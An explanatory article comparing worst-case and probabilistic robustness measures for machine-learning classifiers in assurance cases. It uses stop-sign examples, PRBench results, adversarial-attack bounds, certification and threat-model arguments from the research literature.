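# Worst-case and probabilistic measures of robustness in assurance claims for machine learning

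## What do worst-case and probabilistic robustness measure?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the correct output when its input changes slightly. It became a large research subject after 2013, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give the wrong label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of image classifiers, put the number of papers on the subject at more than 3,000.

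There are two common measures of a classifier's robustness. Worst-case robustness measures whether any permitted change to the input causes an error, while probabilistic robustness measures how often a random change does. The same classifier can score near 100% on probabilistic robustness and near zero on worst-case robustness.

### The classifier and the permitted changes

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, computes a score for every label in a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. For example, x could be a photograph of a stop sign from a camera on a car, represented as a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1. The correct label y is "stop", which the classifier returns for the unaltered photograph.

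The perturbation set is the collection of changes that a robustness claim covers. For the stop sign, let it contain every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than 0.03. The usual notation is ‖δ‖ ≤ γ, where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (here, the largest change to any single pixel value) and the radius γ is 0.03, close to the 8/255 that RobustBench allows on small colour images. An adversarial example is an altered photograph x + δ, with δ in the perturbation set, that the classifier gets wrong. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) mentions such a case, a subtly altered stop sign that an autonomous vehicle mistakes for a speed limit sign.

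A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The stop-sign attacker might want any wrong label, or "speed limit" in particular. The attacker might know every parameter of the network (a white-box attack) or only its outputs (a black-box attack). The attacker can alter each pixel by up to 0.03, which assumes control of the camera's digital output. Someone painting the sign itself has different options. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits can replace the whole picture. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that, for the same reason, attack success rates from different threat models are not directly comparable.

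### Four quantities for one photograph

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts the measures in use by the question that each one answers. There are four.

The simplest is whether an adversarial example exists:

E(x, γ) = 1 if f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ, and 0 otherwise.

Worst-case robustness at x means that E(x, γ) = 0. It either holds or fails, and a single bad change among all the possible ones is enough to make it fail. Even a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a digit has more than 10^200 neighbours by Mu and Lim's count.

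The minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that causes an error:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ with f(x + δ) ≠ y.

If r(x) is 0.012 for the stop sign, an adversarial example exists within a radius of 0.03 but not within 0.01. We can therefore use r(x) to tell whether one exists within any given radius.

The largest loss in the perturbation set is

L*(x, γ) = max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

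Training reduces the loss L, which grows as the model gives less weight to the correct label. Attack algorithms try to increase L because, unlike a yes-or-no answer, it has a slope they can follow. For one choice of L, the maximum loss determines exactly whether an adversarial example exists. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, subtract the correct label's score from a wrong label's score and maximise this margin over the perturbation set. If the largest margin is negative for every wrong label, no adversarial example exists. Other losses indicate errors less exactly. The common cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An altered photograph with 40% on "stop" and the rest spread thinly over many labels therefore has a higher loss than one with 45% on "stop" and 55% on "speed limit", but only the second is misclassified.

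The remaining quantity is probabilistic robustness, the chance that the classifier stays correct under a random change:

PR(x, γ) = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y ], where δ follows a stated distribution on ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

If one applied random changes to the stop-sign photograph for ever, PR is the share of them that would leave the label correct. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, introduced the measure from the other side, as the probability of a violation:

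1 − PR(x, γ) = ∫ 1[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ] p(δ) dδ,

where p is the density of the random changes and 1[·] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. A value of exactly zero, they note, corresponds to the classical case of a network that passes formal verification. That correspondence needs a distribution that gives some weight to every part of the perturbation set. If p ignores a corner of the set, PR can equal 1 while adversarial examples sit in that corner.

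Webb and colleagues proposed their measure partly because minimum distortion conveys little about how common adversarial examples are. Suppose adversarial examples fill one millionth of the perturbation set around the stop sign and all changes are equally likely. Then PR is 0.999999 and E is 1.

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use "probabilistic robustness" for a different property. They draw pairs of inputs from the real-world distribution, keep the pairs that lie close together, and require that with high probability the outputs lie close together too. In what follows, the term means PR(x, γ) or an average of it.

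### From one photograph to a test set

Approving a classifier requires evidence from more than one photograph, so each quantity needs a version for a whole test set. These versions do not all use the same denominator.

Start with the worst case. For N test inputs, the share with no adversarial example is

true robust accuracy = (1/N) Σ [ 1 − E(xᵢ, γ) ].

The name comes from Maleki and Adibi. The perturbation set includes the unchanged input, so a photograph that the classifier already mislabels counts as a failure. The robust accuracy that papers report is a weaker measure, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the particular attacks the evaluators ran.

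For the probabilistic measure, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, use two summaries:

mean PR = (1/n) Σ PR(xᵢ, γ)

ProbAcc(ρ) = the share of the n inputs with PR(xᵢ, γ) ≥ 1 − ρ.

Here n counts only the inputs that the model initially classifies correctly. They exclude misclassified inputs because a model that keeps a wrong answer under noise is "robustly wrong" and deserves no credit. Zhang and colleagues report that the code for an earlier training method appeared to include misclassified inputs in ProbAcc, and they corrected for it.

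An invented test set of ten stop-sign photographs shows what these choices do.

| Photographs | Label before any change | Adversarial example in the set? | PR of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | correct | no | 1 |
| 3 | correct | yes | 0.999 |
| 2 | correct | yes | 0.9 |
| 1 | wrong | not applicable | left out |

True robust accuracy is 4 out of 10, or 40%. Mean PR is 8.797 out of 9, or 97.7%. Including the mislabelled photograph with a score of zero would lower the mean to 88.0%. ProbAcc(0.01) is 7 out of 9, or 78%, and tightening the tolerance ρ to 0.0001 lowers it to 44%. Mu and Lim object to measures of this kind because the tolerance is one more parameter that someone has to justify.

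The distribution of the random changes also needs justifying. *PRBench* includes an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images. With the same model and images and a radius of 0.08, mean PR is 76.19% under uniform noise, 61.88% under Gaussian noise and 60.98% under Laplace noise. A PR figure is therefore incomplete without its distribution, much as a robust accuracy figure is incomplete without its perturbation set.

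One can also average the largest loss or the minimum distortion over a test set, and Carlini and colleagues give formulas for both. The mean minimum distortion can be large even if tiny changes to a few of the photographs would cause errors.

### What an attack or a proof establishes

All three worst-case quantities are hard to compute exactly. For networks with standard ReLU units, the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that for one way of measuring the size of a distortion, no fast algorithm can even approximate the minimum distortion well unless P = NP. In practice, people therefore compute upper and lower bounds.

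Attacks bound worst-case robustness from above. An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a widely used attack, computes which small pixel changes raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, pulls the result back inside the perturbation set, and repeats. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on the altered photograph. A failed search shows very little. There may be no adversarial example, but the step size may also have been wrong, or the model may have gradient masking, a property that makes its gradients useless to attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and a failed attack rules out only that one attack.

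Random testing is weaker still as evidence about the worst case. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Webb and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in their own method, where finding a violation among the samples proves that violations exist, but finding none gives only a statistical estimate.

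Certificates give a lower bound on worst-case robustness. Computing exactly which scores a network can produce over the whole perturbation set is hard, so a verifier computes a larger, simpler region that is sure to contain them all. If "stop" has the highest score everywhere in that region, the verifier issues a certificate, which proves, if the verifier is sound, that the perturbation set contains no adversarial example. If "stop" loses somewhere in the region, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those scores. Failing to get a certificate therefore does not prove that the network is vulnerable.

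For the minimum distortion this gives

certified radius ≤ r(x) ≤ size of the smallest adversarial example found.

If a verifier certifies the stop sign up to 0.005 and an attack succeeds at 0.012, a claim of robustness at 0.004 is true, a claim at 0.03 is false, and a claim at 0.008 is undecided. Early verifiers left wide gaps between the certified bound and the smallest successful attack. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, on ten images of handwritten digits, certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the bounds from PGD attacks, except for networks trained for certification.

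True robust accuracy is likewise bounded below by the share of inputs with a certificate and above by the share on which every attack failed. In Maleki and Adibi's example with a digit classifier, the tighter of two verifiers certified 22% of the inputs when run alone, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. First running a verifier that needs less compute raised the certified share to 36%. The classifier was the same in both runs, so the rise reflects only a difference in proof effort. Attacks showed that true robust accuracy was at most 48%. The bounds can also be too far apart to be of much use. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes a text classifier that is about 87% accurate on ordinary documents. When an attacker swaps words for synonyms, its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between 0% and about 50%.

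This difference in evidence also affects what can refute a claim. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a single counterexample inside the certified radius falsifies a certificate. A reported robust accuracy of 60%, however, is not falsified by a new adversarial example, because that figure already means the model fails on 40% of inputs.

### Claims, and the two questions behind them

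These figures matter outside research papers when someone uses them to justify putting a system into service. That justification is set out in an assurance case, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes as a reasoned and auditable artifact that supports a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. It ultimately rests on evidence, such as test results or a formal analysis, and the argument links the two.

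Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, who applied this scheme to an experimental autonomous vehicle, observe that top-level claims such as "the system is adequately secure" are too vague for any evidence to support or refute. Somebody has to make them precise. "The sign classifier is robust" has the same defect, and there are at least two ways to repair it:

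- In use, the classifier mislabels fewer than one stop sign in 10,000.
- No change of at most 0.03 per pixel makes the classifier mislabel any of these 1,000 photographs.

The claim about use concerns reliability, which is how often the classifier will fail in use. Reliability depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in service, and on how often each kind of disturbance occurs. The claim about pixel changes concerns security, or whether someone can make the classifier fail. Security depends on which changes an attacker can make, because an attacker picks the change instead of waiting for it to occur by chance. Zhao accordingly links worst-case measures to system security and PR to safety and reliability.

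Reliability can be a demanding standard even without an attacker. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested a ResNet-18 that classifies images of bowel tissue. It classified 90.68% of clean images correctly, but its PR was 40.20% under motion blur, and 62.84% and 76.83% under the two directions of brightness change. Microscope images can blur without an attack. For settings like this, Mangal and colleagues argue that the worst case is too strict a standard, since an error on a very unlikely input may be acceptable in practice.

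A worst-case figure also leaves some security questions open. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that proofs about small neighbourhoods give much confidence. The neighbourhoods are arbitrary, and an attacker could simply cover the stop sign. Nobody can list all future inputs in advance, and the 1,000 certificates in the example guarantee nothing about a 1,001st photograph.

Carlini and colleagues recommend worst-case analysis even to developers who expect no attacker, because if a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that chance will not either. But passing random tests does not show that a system would withstand an adversary. A sign classifier that stayed correct through a million random changes may still have an adversarial example that a gradient search would find.

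## How can a classifier score near 100% on one measure and zero on the other?

PRBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues released in November 2025, shows how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be because it reports both for the same models. The models cover seven image datasets, ten network architectures and 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues estimated PR by applying 100 random changes to each test image, and worst-case robustness by running PGD and several other attacks. The most effective attack was AutoAttack, a standard package of attack algorithms.

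The table below compares three copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for changes of at most 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel value. The standard copy was trained on unaltered images, and the second was trained with uniform random noise added to every image. The third went through adversarial training, which runs a PGD attack on each batch of training images and then trains the network to label the altered images correctly.

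| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Mean PR | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The standard network failed on essentially every test image under AutoAttack. But for about nine in ten of the images it classified correctly, at most one in 100 random changes caused an error. The same happens with much larger networks. After standard training, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters had a mean PR of 99.30% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

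Mean PR excludes the images that a network mislabels before any change, while robust accuracy counts them as failures. This cannot explain the gap in the first two rows, where robust accuracy would still be zero if those images were excluded. In the third row, the adversarially trained network mislabels 16% of unchanged images, and excluding them raises its robust accuracy from 46% to 55%.

If we instead count every image mislabelled before noise is added as a failure, accuracy under noise is 92.6% for the standard network, 93.3% for the noise-trained one and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, which has the highest PR.

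### Distance to a flat boundary

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why random noise so rarely causes an error when an attack almost always can. It starts with the simplest case, a classifier with a flat decision boundary. The decision boundary is the surface where two labels have equal scores. The classifier is right on one side of it and wrong on the other.

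Take a correctly classified image whose straight-line distance to the boundary is d. This is its minimum distortion, with size now measured as ordinary Euclidean length instead of the largest change to one pixel. Add Gaussian noise, which shifts each of the n pixel values independently by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to the boundary never changes the label, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Whichever way the boundary faces, that part is a single normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An error occurs when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

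μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but the length of the noise depends on it. Each of the n pixel values adds σ² on average to the squared length, so a typical noise vector has length σ√n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Typical noise has length 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54, about 24 times that distance. In three dimensions the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than that.

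Lowering the error rate does surprisingly little:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noise length ÷ that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. For the nearest error to be as far away as typical noise, the error rate would have to be below 10^−600, which no test could measure.

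PRBench limits each pixel value separately, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose the boundary is flat and each of the n pixel values affects the margin between two labels equally strongly, some upwards and some downwards. Uniform random changes of up to γ mostly cancel, and their combined effect has a standard deviation proportional to γ√(n/3). An attacker moves every pixel value by the full γ in the harmful direction, which has an effect proportional to γn. This is √(3n) times the standard deviation of the random effect, or 96 times for a CIFAR-10 image. If 1% of random changes cause an error, the margin is 2.33 standard deviations wide, and the attacker can cross it with about a fortieth of the permitted change. The attacker's advantage is smaller if the margin depends on only a few pixels.

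### Partly random changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already studied this gap in *Robustness of classifiers* by asking how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. In n dimensions, only about 1/√n of a random step points towards a flat boundary, so the image must move roughly √n times the minimum distortion, or about 55 times for CIFAR-10. The multiple varies a lot from one random direction to the next.

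They also considered an attacker who can freely combine only m randomly chosen directions out of the n. The smallest successful change is then about √(n/m) times the minimum distortion. When m is 1% of n, the change is only ten times the minimum distortion and may still be too small for a person to see.

In one demonstration, the attacker could alter a photograph only by adding combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. This left about one free direction for every 228 dimensions. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple". A security argument that relies on the attacker having only partial control of the input is therefore weaker than one might expect, because most of the protection against random noise comes from the attacker having no choice of direction at all.

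### Curved boundaries

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so the formula for d need not hold for them. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error regions of any shape. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ, the probability that a noisy copy of an image falls in E, be below one half. Then

median distance from a noisy copy to E ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

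with equality when the boundary is flat. For a given error rate in noise, then, a flat boundary is the best case. Any other shape brings errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, however the developers built or trained the classifier. The only way to raise that limit at a given noise level is to make fewer errors in noise.

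But the theorem concerns distances from noisy copies, while a robustness claim usually concerns distance from the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. With σ at 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that sphere. The typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would have no error closer than 5.71. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a clean image has an adversarial example nearby just because the classifier sometimes errs in noise. Whether it has one depends on the shape of the decision boundary in real networks, which has to be determined by experiment.

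### How closely real networks fit the formula

Ford and colleagues tested networks on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some networks were trained normally, some with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to look for the nearest error and compared its distance from the image with the flat-boundary prediction, 2.33σ. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

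The fit is looser for individual images. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance to the nearest error was 0.081, and the nearest error PGD found was at 0.159. The error rate printed beside this example, 0.21%, would give a prediction of 0.115, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint, but the error was further away than either prediction. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246, based on the 0.1% of noisy copies that the network labelled "miniature poodle". An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, and an attack aimed at any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

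So the formula reasonably indicates the scale at which errors appear, but it gives no safe distance for a particular image. As with any attack, the distances PGD found are only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for an error near each copy, and recorded the median distance to those errors. For all five networks, the distances were already close to the theoretical maximum that the isoperimetric inequality sets for their error rates.

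Fawzi and colleagues tested their prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured distance in a random set of directions by the predicted distance, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the dimensions. Individual results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for the digit classifier at that setting.

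Their proof requires the boundary between each pair of nearby labels to be nearly flat, and the requirement becomes stricter as m shrinks. Curvature is hard to measure in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. In these slices, the boundaries looked almost flat except where the regions of several labels met.

### What one figure implies about the other

For a single image, worst-case robustness guarantees a probabilistic robustness (PR) of 1, but a PR just below 1 is almost no guide to how close the nearest adversarial example is.

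Robust accuracy over a test set gives a valid but weak lower bound on mean PR. If the adversarially trained ResNet-18's true robust accuracy were 46.34%, at least 55% of the images it classifies correctly would have a PR of 1, so its mean PR would be at least 55%. The measured mean was 99.63%. The bound is also uncertain because AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples. High PR gives no lower bound on robust accuracy. The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks differ by half a percentage point in PR and by 46 points in robust accuracy.

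This asymmetry appears throughout PRBench's comparison of training methods. Adversarial training raised both figures, while training on random noise raised PR but left robust accuracy at or near zero, as did a method that concentrates on the worst of its random samples. Which of the six adversarial methods ranks first depends on the attack, but on this network all six had a PR above 99% and a robust accuracy of at least 44%.

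Ford and colleagues reported that noise training moderately improves adversarial robustness, which seems to conflict with a row of zeros. But the two experiments used very different noise. Ford and colleagues trained with a σ of up to 0.4, while the other experiment used uniform noise within 8/255, which has a standard deviation of only 0.018. Robust accuracy at one fixed radius can also stay the same when robustness improves. If the minimum distortion of every image doubled from 1/255 to 2/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 would still be zero.

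Adversarial training does not improve performance under every kind of noise. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits was correct on 78.2% of images under Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned the shortcut of applying a threshold to pixel values, which removes small changes and violates the flat-boundary assumption. Noise this strong changes about a third of pixel values by more than 0.3, the limit that the adversarial training covered.

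PRBench contains a milder case of the same reversal. On handwritten digits with Gaussian noise, adversarial training gave a higher PR than standard training at the training radius of 0.3 (99.85% against 99.07%), but a lower PR at 0.45 (90.42% against 92.47%). PR measured inside the training radius is therefore poor evidence of PR under stronger noise.

Zhang and colleagues propose a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at PR, because adversarial training already delivers high PR. They present this as a pattern in their own evaluation that needs further testing, and they do not consider methods aimed at PR obsolete.

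Their own results give reasons for caution. On the ResNet-18, adversarial training took 30 seconds per pass through the training data, against 3 for noise training. Mean PR fell by 11.4 percentage points between training and test images with adversarial training, against 4.8 with noise training. The loss of accuracy on unchanged images also reduces reliability, but PR excludes it by definition. When all test images are counted, the noise-trained network is ahead by almost ten points for noise within 0.03. At a radius of 0.12, the adversarially trained network leads, with 79.5% of noisy images correct, against 66.4% for the noise-trained network and 44.6% for the standard one. Which training method is more reliable in use therefore depends on how strong the noise will be.

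## Which quantity answers a security question?

The security question is whether an attacker can make the classifier fail. Probabilistic robustness (PR) does not answer this if the attacker can study the classifier first, because PR is calculated on the assumption that changes to the input come from a fixed distribution. Worst-case robustness does not require this assumption, but it covers only the changes in the perturbation set, and many attackers are not limited to those changes.

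### Who chooses the input

Computer security engineers drew this distinction long before the current work on image classifiers. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes reliable software as software that works despite random errors and mistakes, on "Murphy's computer". The name plays on the title of an earlier paper, Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan’s Computer*, which discusses the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify their users. These exchanges have only two to five messages, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after they were published. They are hard to get right because a hostile opponent can alter messages at will and makes things go wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

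The same reasoning applies to a stop-sign classifier. In ordinary use, rain, dirt and camera noise change the photographs in ways that do not depend on the classifier's parameters. Engineers can therefore measure how often each disturbance occurs, estimate PR under that distribution, and expect a similar failure rate as long as conditions stay the same.

An attacker's inputs depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) makes this point about spam filters. Standard filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words to their emails and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When developers updated the filters, spammers found new tricks. Some learning methods can adapt to data that drift over time, but Dalvi and colleagues note that they do not allow the drift to be "a function of the classifier itself".

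We can write the difference down. Let A(x, f) be the change that an attacker picks for input x after studying the classifier f. Then

failure rate by chance = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y ], where δ follows the density p,

failure under attack = 1 if f(x + A(x, f)) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

The density p does not appear in the second line. The attack works if the attacker finds one harmful change, however little probability p assigns to such changes.

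In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on adversarial examples, Goodfellow (2018) raises a further problem. Ordinary testing assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs and are independent of each other. An attacker can violate the first assumption by choosing unusual inputs, and the second by finding one input that causes a mistake and sending it every time. A failure that would occur by chance once in a million inputs then occurs on every input the attacker sends, unless the model's output is partly random.

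### A million random tries

Suppose a random change causes an error with probability 10^−6, so PR is 0.999999. If someone tries k independent random changes, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − 10^−6)^k.

| Random tries | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

Even an unskilled attacker can find a failure that has a one-in-a-million probability, given enough tries. At 1,000 queries a second, a million tries take less than 17 minutes. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also run them in private, where the defender cannot count or block them.

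A guided search needs far fewer queries. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the decision boundary is flat, as in the previous section. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can change one pixel value at a time to learn whether raising or lowering it moves the image toward the boundary. That takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image. The attacker then moves every pixel value in its harmful direction at once. By the same arithmetic as before, if one random change in a million causes an error, about a twentieth of the permitted change is enough for this attack. An attacker who knows the network's parameters can get all 3,072 directions from one gradient calculation instead of querying the classifier. Real boundaries curve, so attacks such as PGD recompute the gradient after each step.

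The attacker does not need to know the parameters either. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* and gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to evade it, which they demonstrated on spam data.

Webb and colleagues found that a guided search can detect violations that random sampling misses, even on a tiny network. The network had six inputs and predicted whether two cars would collide. Formal verification had already established that 172 of the tested properties had violations. A random search using ten billion inputs per property found no violation for eight of these. Their estimator, which moves towards violations in stages, found at least one violation for each of the 172 with substantially fewer samples. A typical run took three seconds, compared with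 three minutes for the random search.

The leading advocates of PR do not offer it as a defence against attackers who search for counterexamples. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit situations with "an explicit and effective adversary", where the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Zhao links PR to safety rather than security, and considers worst-case evaluation often unnecessary for models in benign environments.

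### Does the number of errors matter to an attacker?

There is still some disagreement about whether making errors rarer helps at all. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that if we are unsure what attackers want and can do, a larger volume of errors in the input space should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, dissents in a separate subsection. He argues that the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant to security, which depends instead on whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably, and are shared by different models.

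Goodfellow's example is the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. It usually produces one altered image for a given image and model. Uniform noise has zero probability of producing that altered image, yet most undefended models misclassify it.

Goodfellow's argument is stronger when attackers can search for errors. Two networks in the previous section had almost equal PR but very different robust accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues are right about attackers who can only guess, since a guess succeeds more often when errors are more common.

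### Attackers who cannot search

The case against PR depends on the attacker choosing inputs in response to the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model defines a distribution over inputs. The defender can sample from that distribution and measure how often the attack works. A probability can therefore describe robustness to a deliberate attack if the attacker commits to the attack before seeing the model.

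A probabilistic measure suits the case of a stranger who picks up someone's phone. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, the probability that a random person could unlock a phone with Face ID, its face recognition system, is less than one in a million. The phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts, so the stranger's chance is at most five in a million even if the figure applies to each attempt separately. A worst-case measure would be useless here, because some face or mask that unlocks the phone surely exists, but the stranger has no way to look for it.

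The figure applies only to a random person. Apple warns that the probability is higher for twins, for siblings who look like the owner, and for children under 13. It treats masks and other spoofing as a separate problem with its own protections.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face readers, makes this separation in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The document defines the false accept rate using "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger. According to a note, this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. To measure resistance to such attacks, laboratories test products with 14 types of fake, such as artificial fingerprints or masks. At the highest level for device components, the limit is 0.01% for zero-effort impostors and 7% for fakes, so a certified product may accept a fake 700 times as often as a stranger. At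 7% per try, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once about 30% of the time.

That 7% is the success rate of the laboratory's own fakes. A better fake might succeed more often, so the 7% is not a worst case either.

Limiting the number of queries does not always stop an attacker from learning how to fool a model. Goodfellow reproduces an experiment in which Liu and colleagues attacked each of five image networks with adversarial examples built using only the other four. Without any queries to the target network, the attack reduced its accuracy on these images to between 0% and 6%. To rely on a probability, a defender has to show that the attacker can learn nothing useful from the model or from similar models, which is hard when anyone can download or train one.

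### Attackers who are not limited to small changes

The most serious objection to worst-case figures is that the usual perturbation sets do not describe real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only by a small amount, as measured by a norm such as the largest change to any pixel. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for real systems that fit various rules:

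| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can detect | none found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | a pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine | a disguise that gets a banned person past a camera and guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | spam, or malware that still works |
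| Any input at all | an attempt to unlock a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues found no case in which an attack depended on making a change less noticeable, though doing so would sometimes benefit the attacker, perhaps because the change would take longer to detect. People watching a pirated match do not mind that someone has cropped it. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

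They argue that the usual example, an adversarial stop sign, is especially weak. Making a subtle one takes effort and expertise and may not fool the car, while knocking the sign over takes neither and always works. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. At the time, no attack limited to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel had broken it. When they let the attacker change background pixels freely while leaving the digit readable, robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random position and angle, and needed a median of six queries to find an error.

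The line attack is random. If all images were equally vulnerable, a median of six would mean that roughly one line in eight or nine causes an error. A PR estimate that used random lines would have revealed the weakness at once, while a certificate for changes of up to 0.3 would have missed it. So a low PR under a realistic distribution is good evidence that a system is insecure, even though a high PR is poor evidence that it is secure.

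A defence can even help an attacker who can choose which image to submit. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model misclassifies one. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the previous section mislabels 16% of unmodified images, against 5% for the standard network. An attacker would need about six images on average to find an error in the adversarially trained network and about 19 in the standard one.

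### What remains of the worst case

These objections concern the choice of perturbation set. A defender could in principle answer them by enlarging the set to include everything the attacker can do, so they are not reasons to average over the attacker's options.

In practice, nobody can write down the set of all pictures that still show a stop sign. Goodfellow explains that this is partly why researchers adopted small norm-bounded changes. A picture very close to a labelled one almost certainly has the same label, so they can score a classifier without asking people to label every altered image. Goodfellow calls this kind of test a toy game for basic research and does not regard it as a model of real security problems.

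The other obstacle is that a claim about a realistic set would usually be false. Gilmer and colleagues cite work on an artificial dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model's test error was below 10^−8. If the attacker has enough freedom, an error almost always exists, so knowing that one exists does not help anyone choose between two systems.

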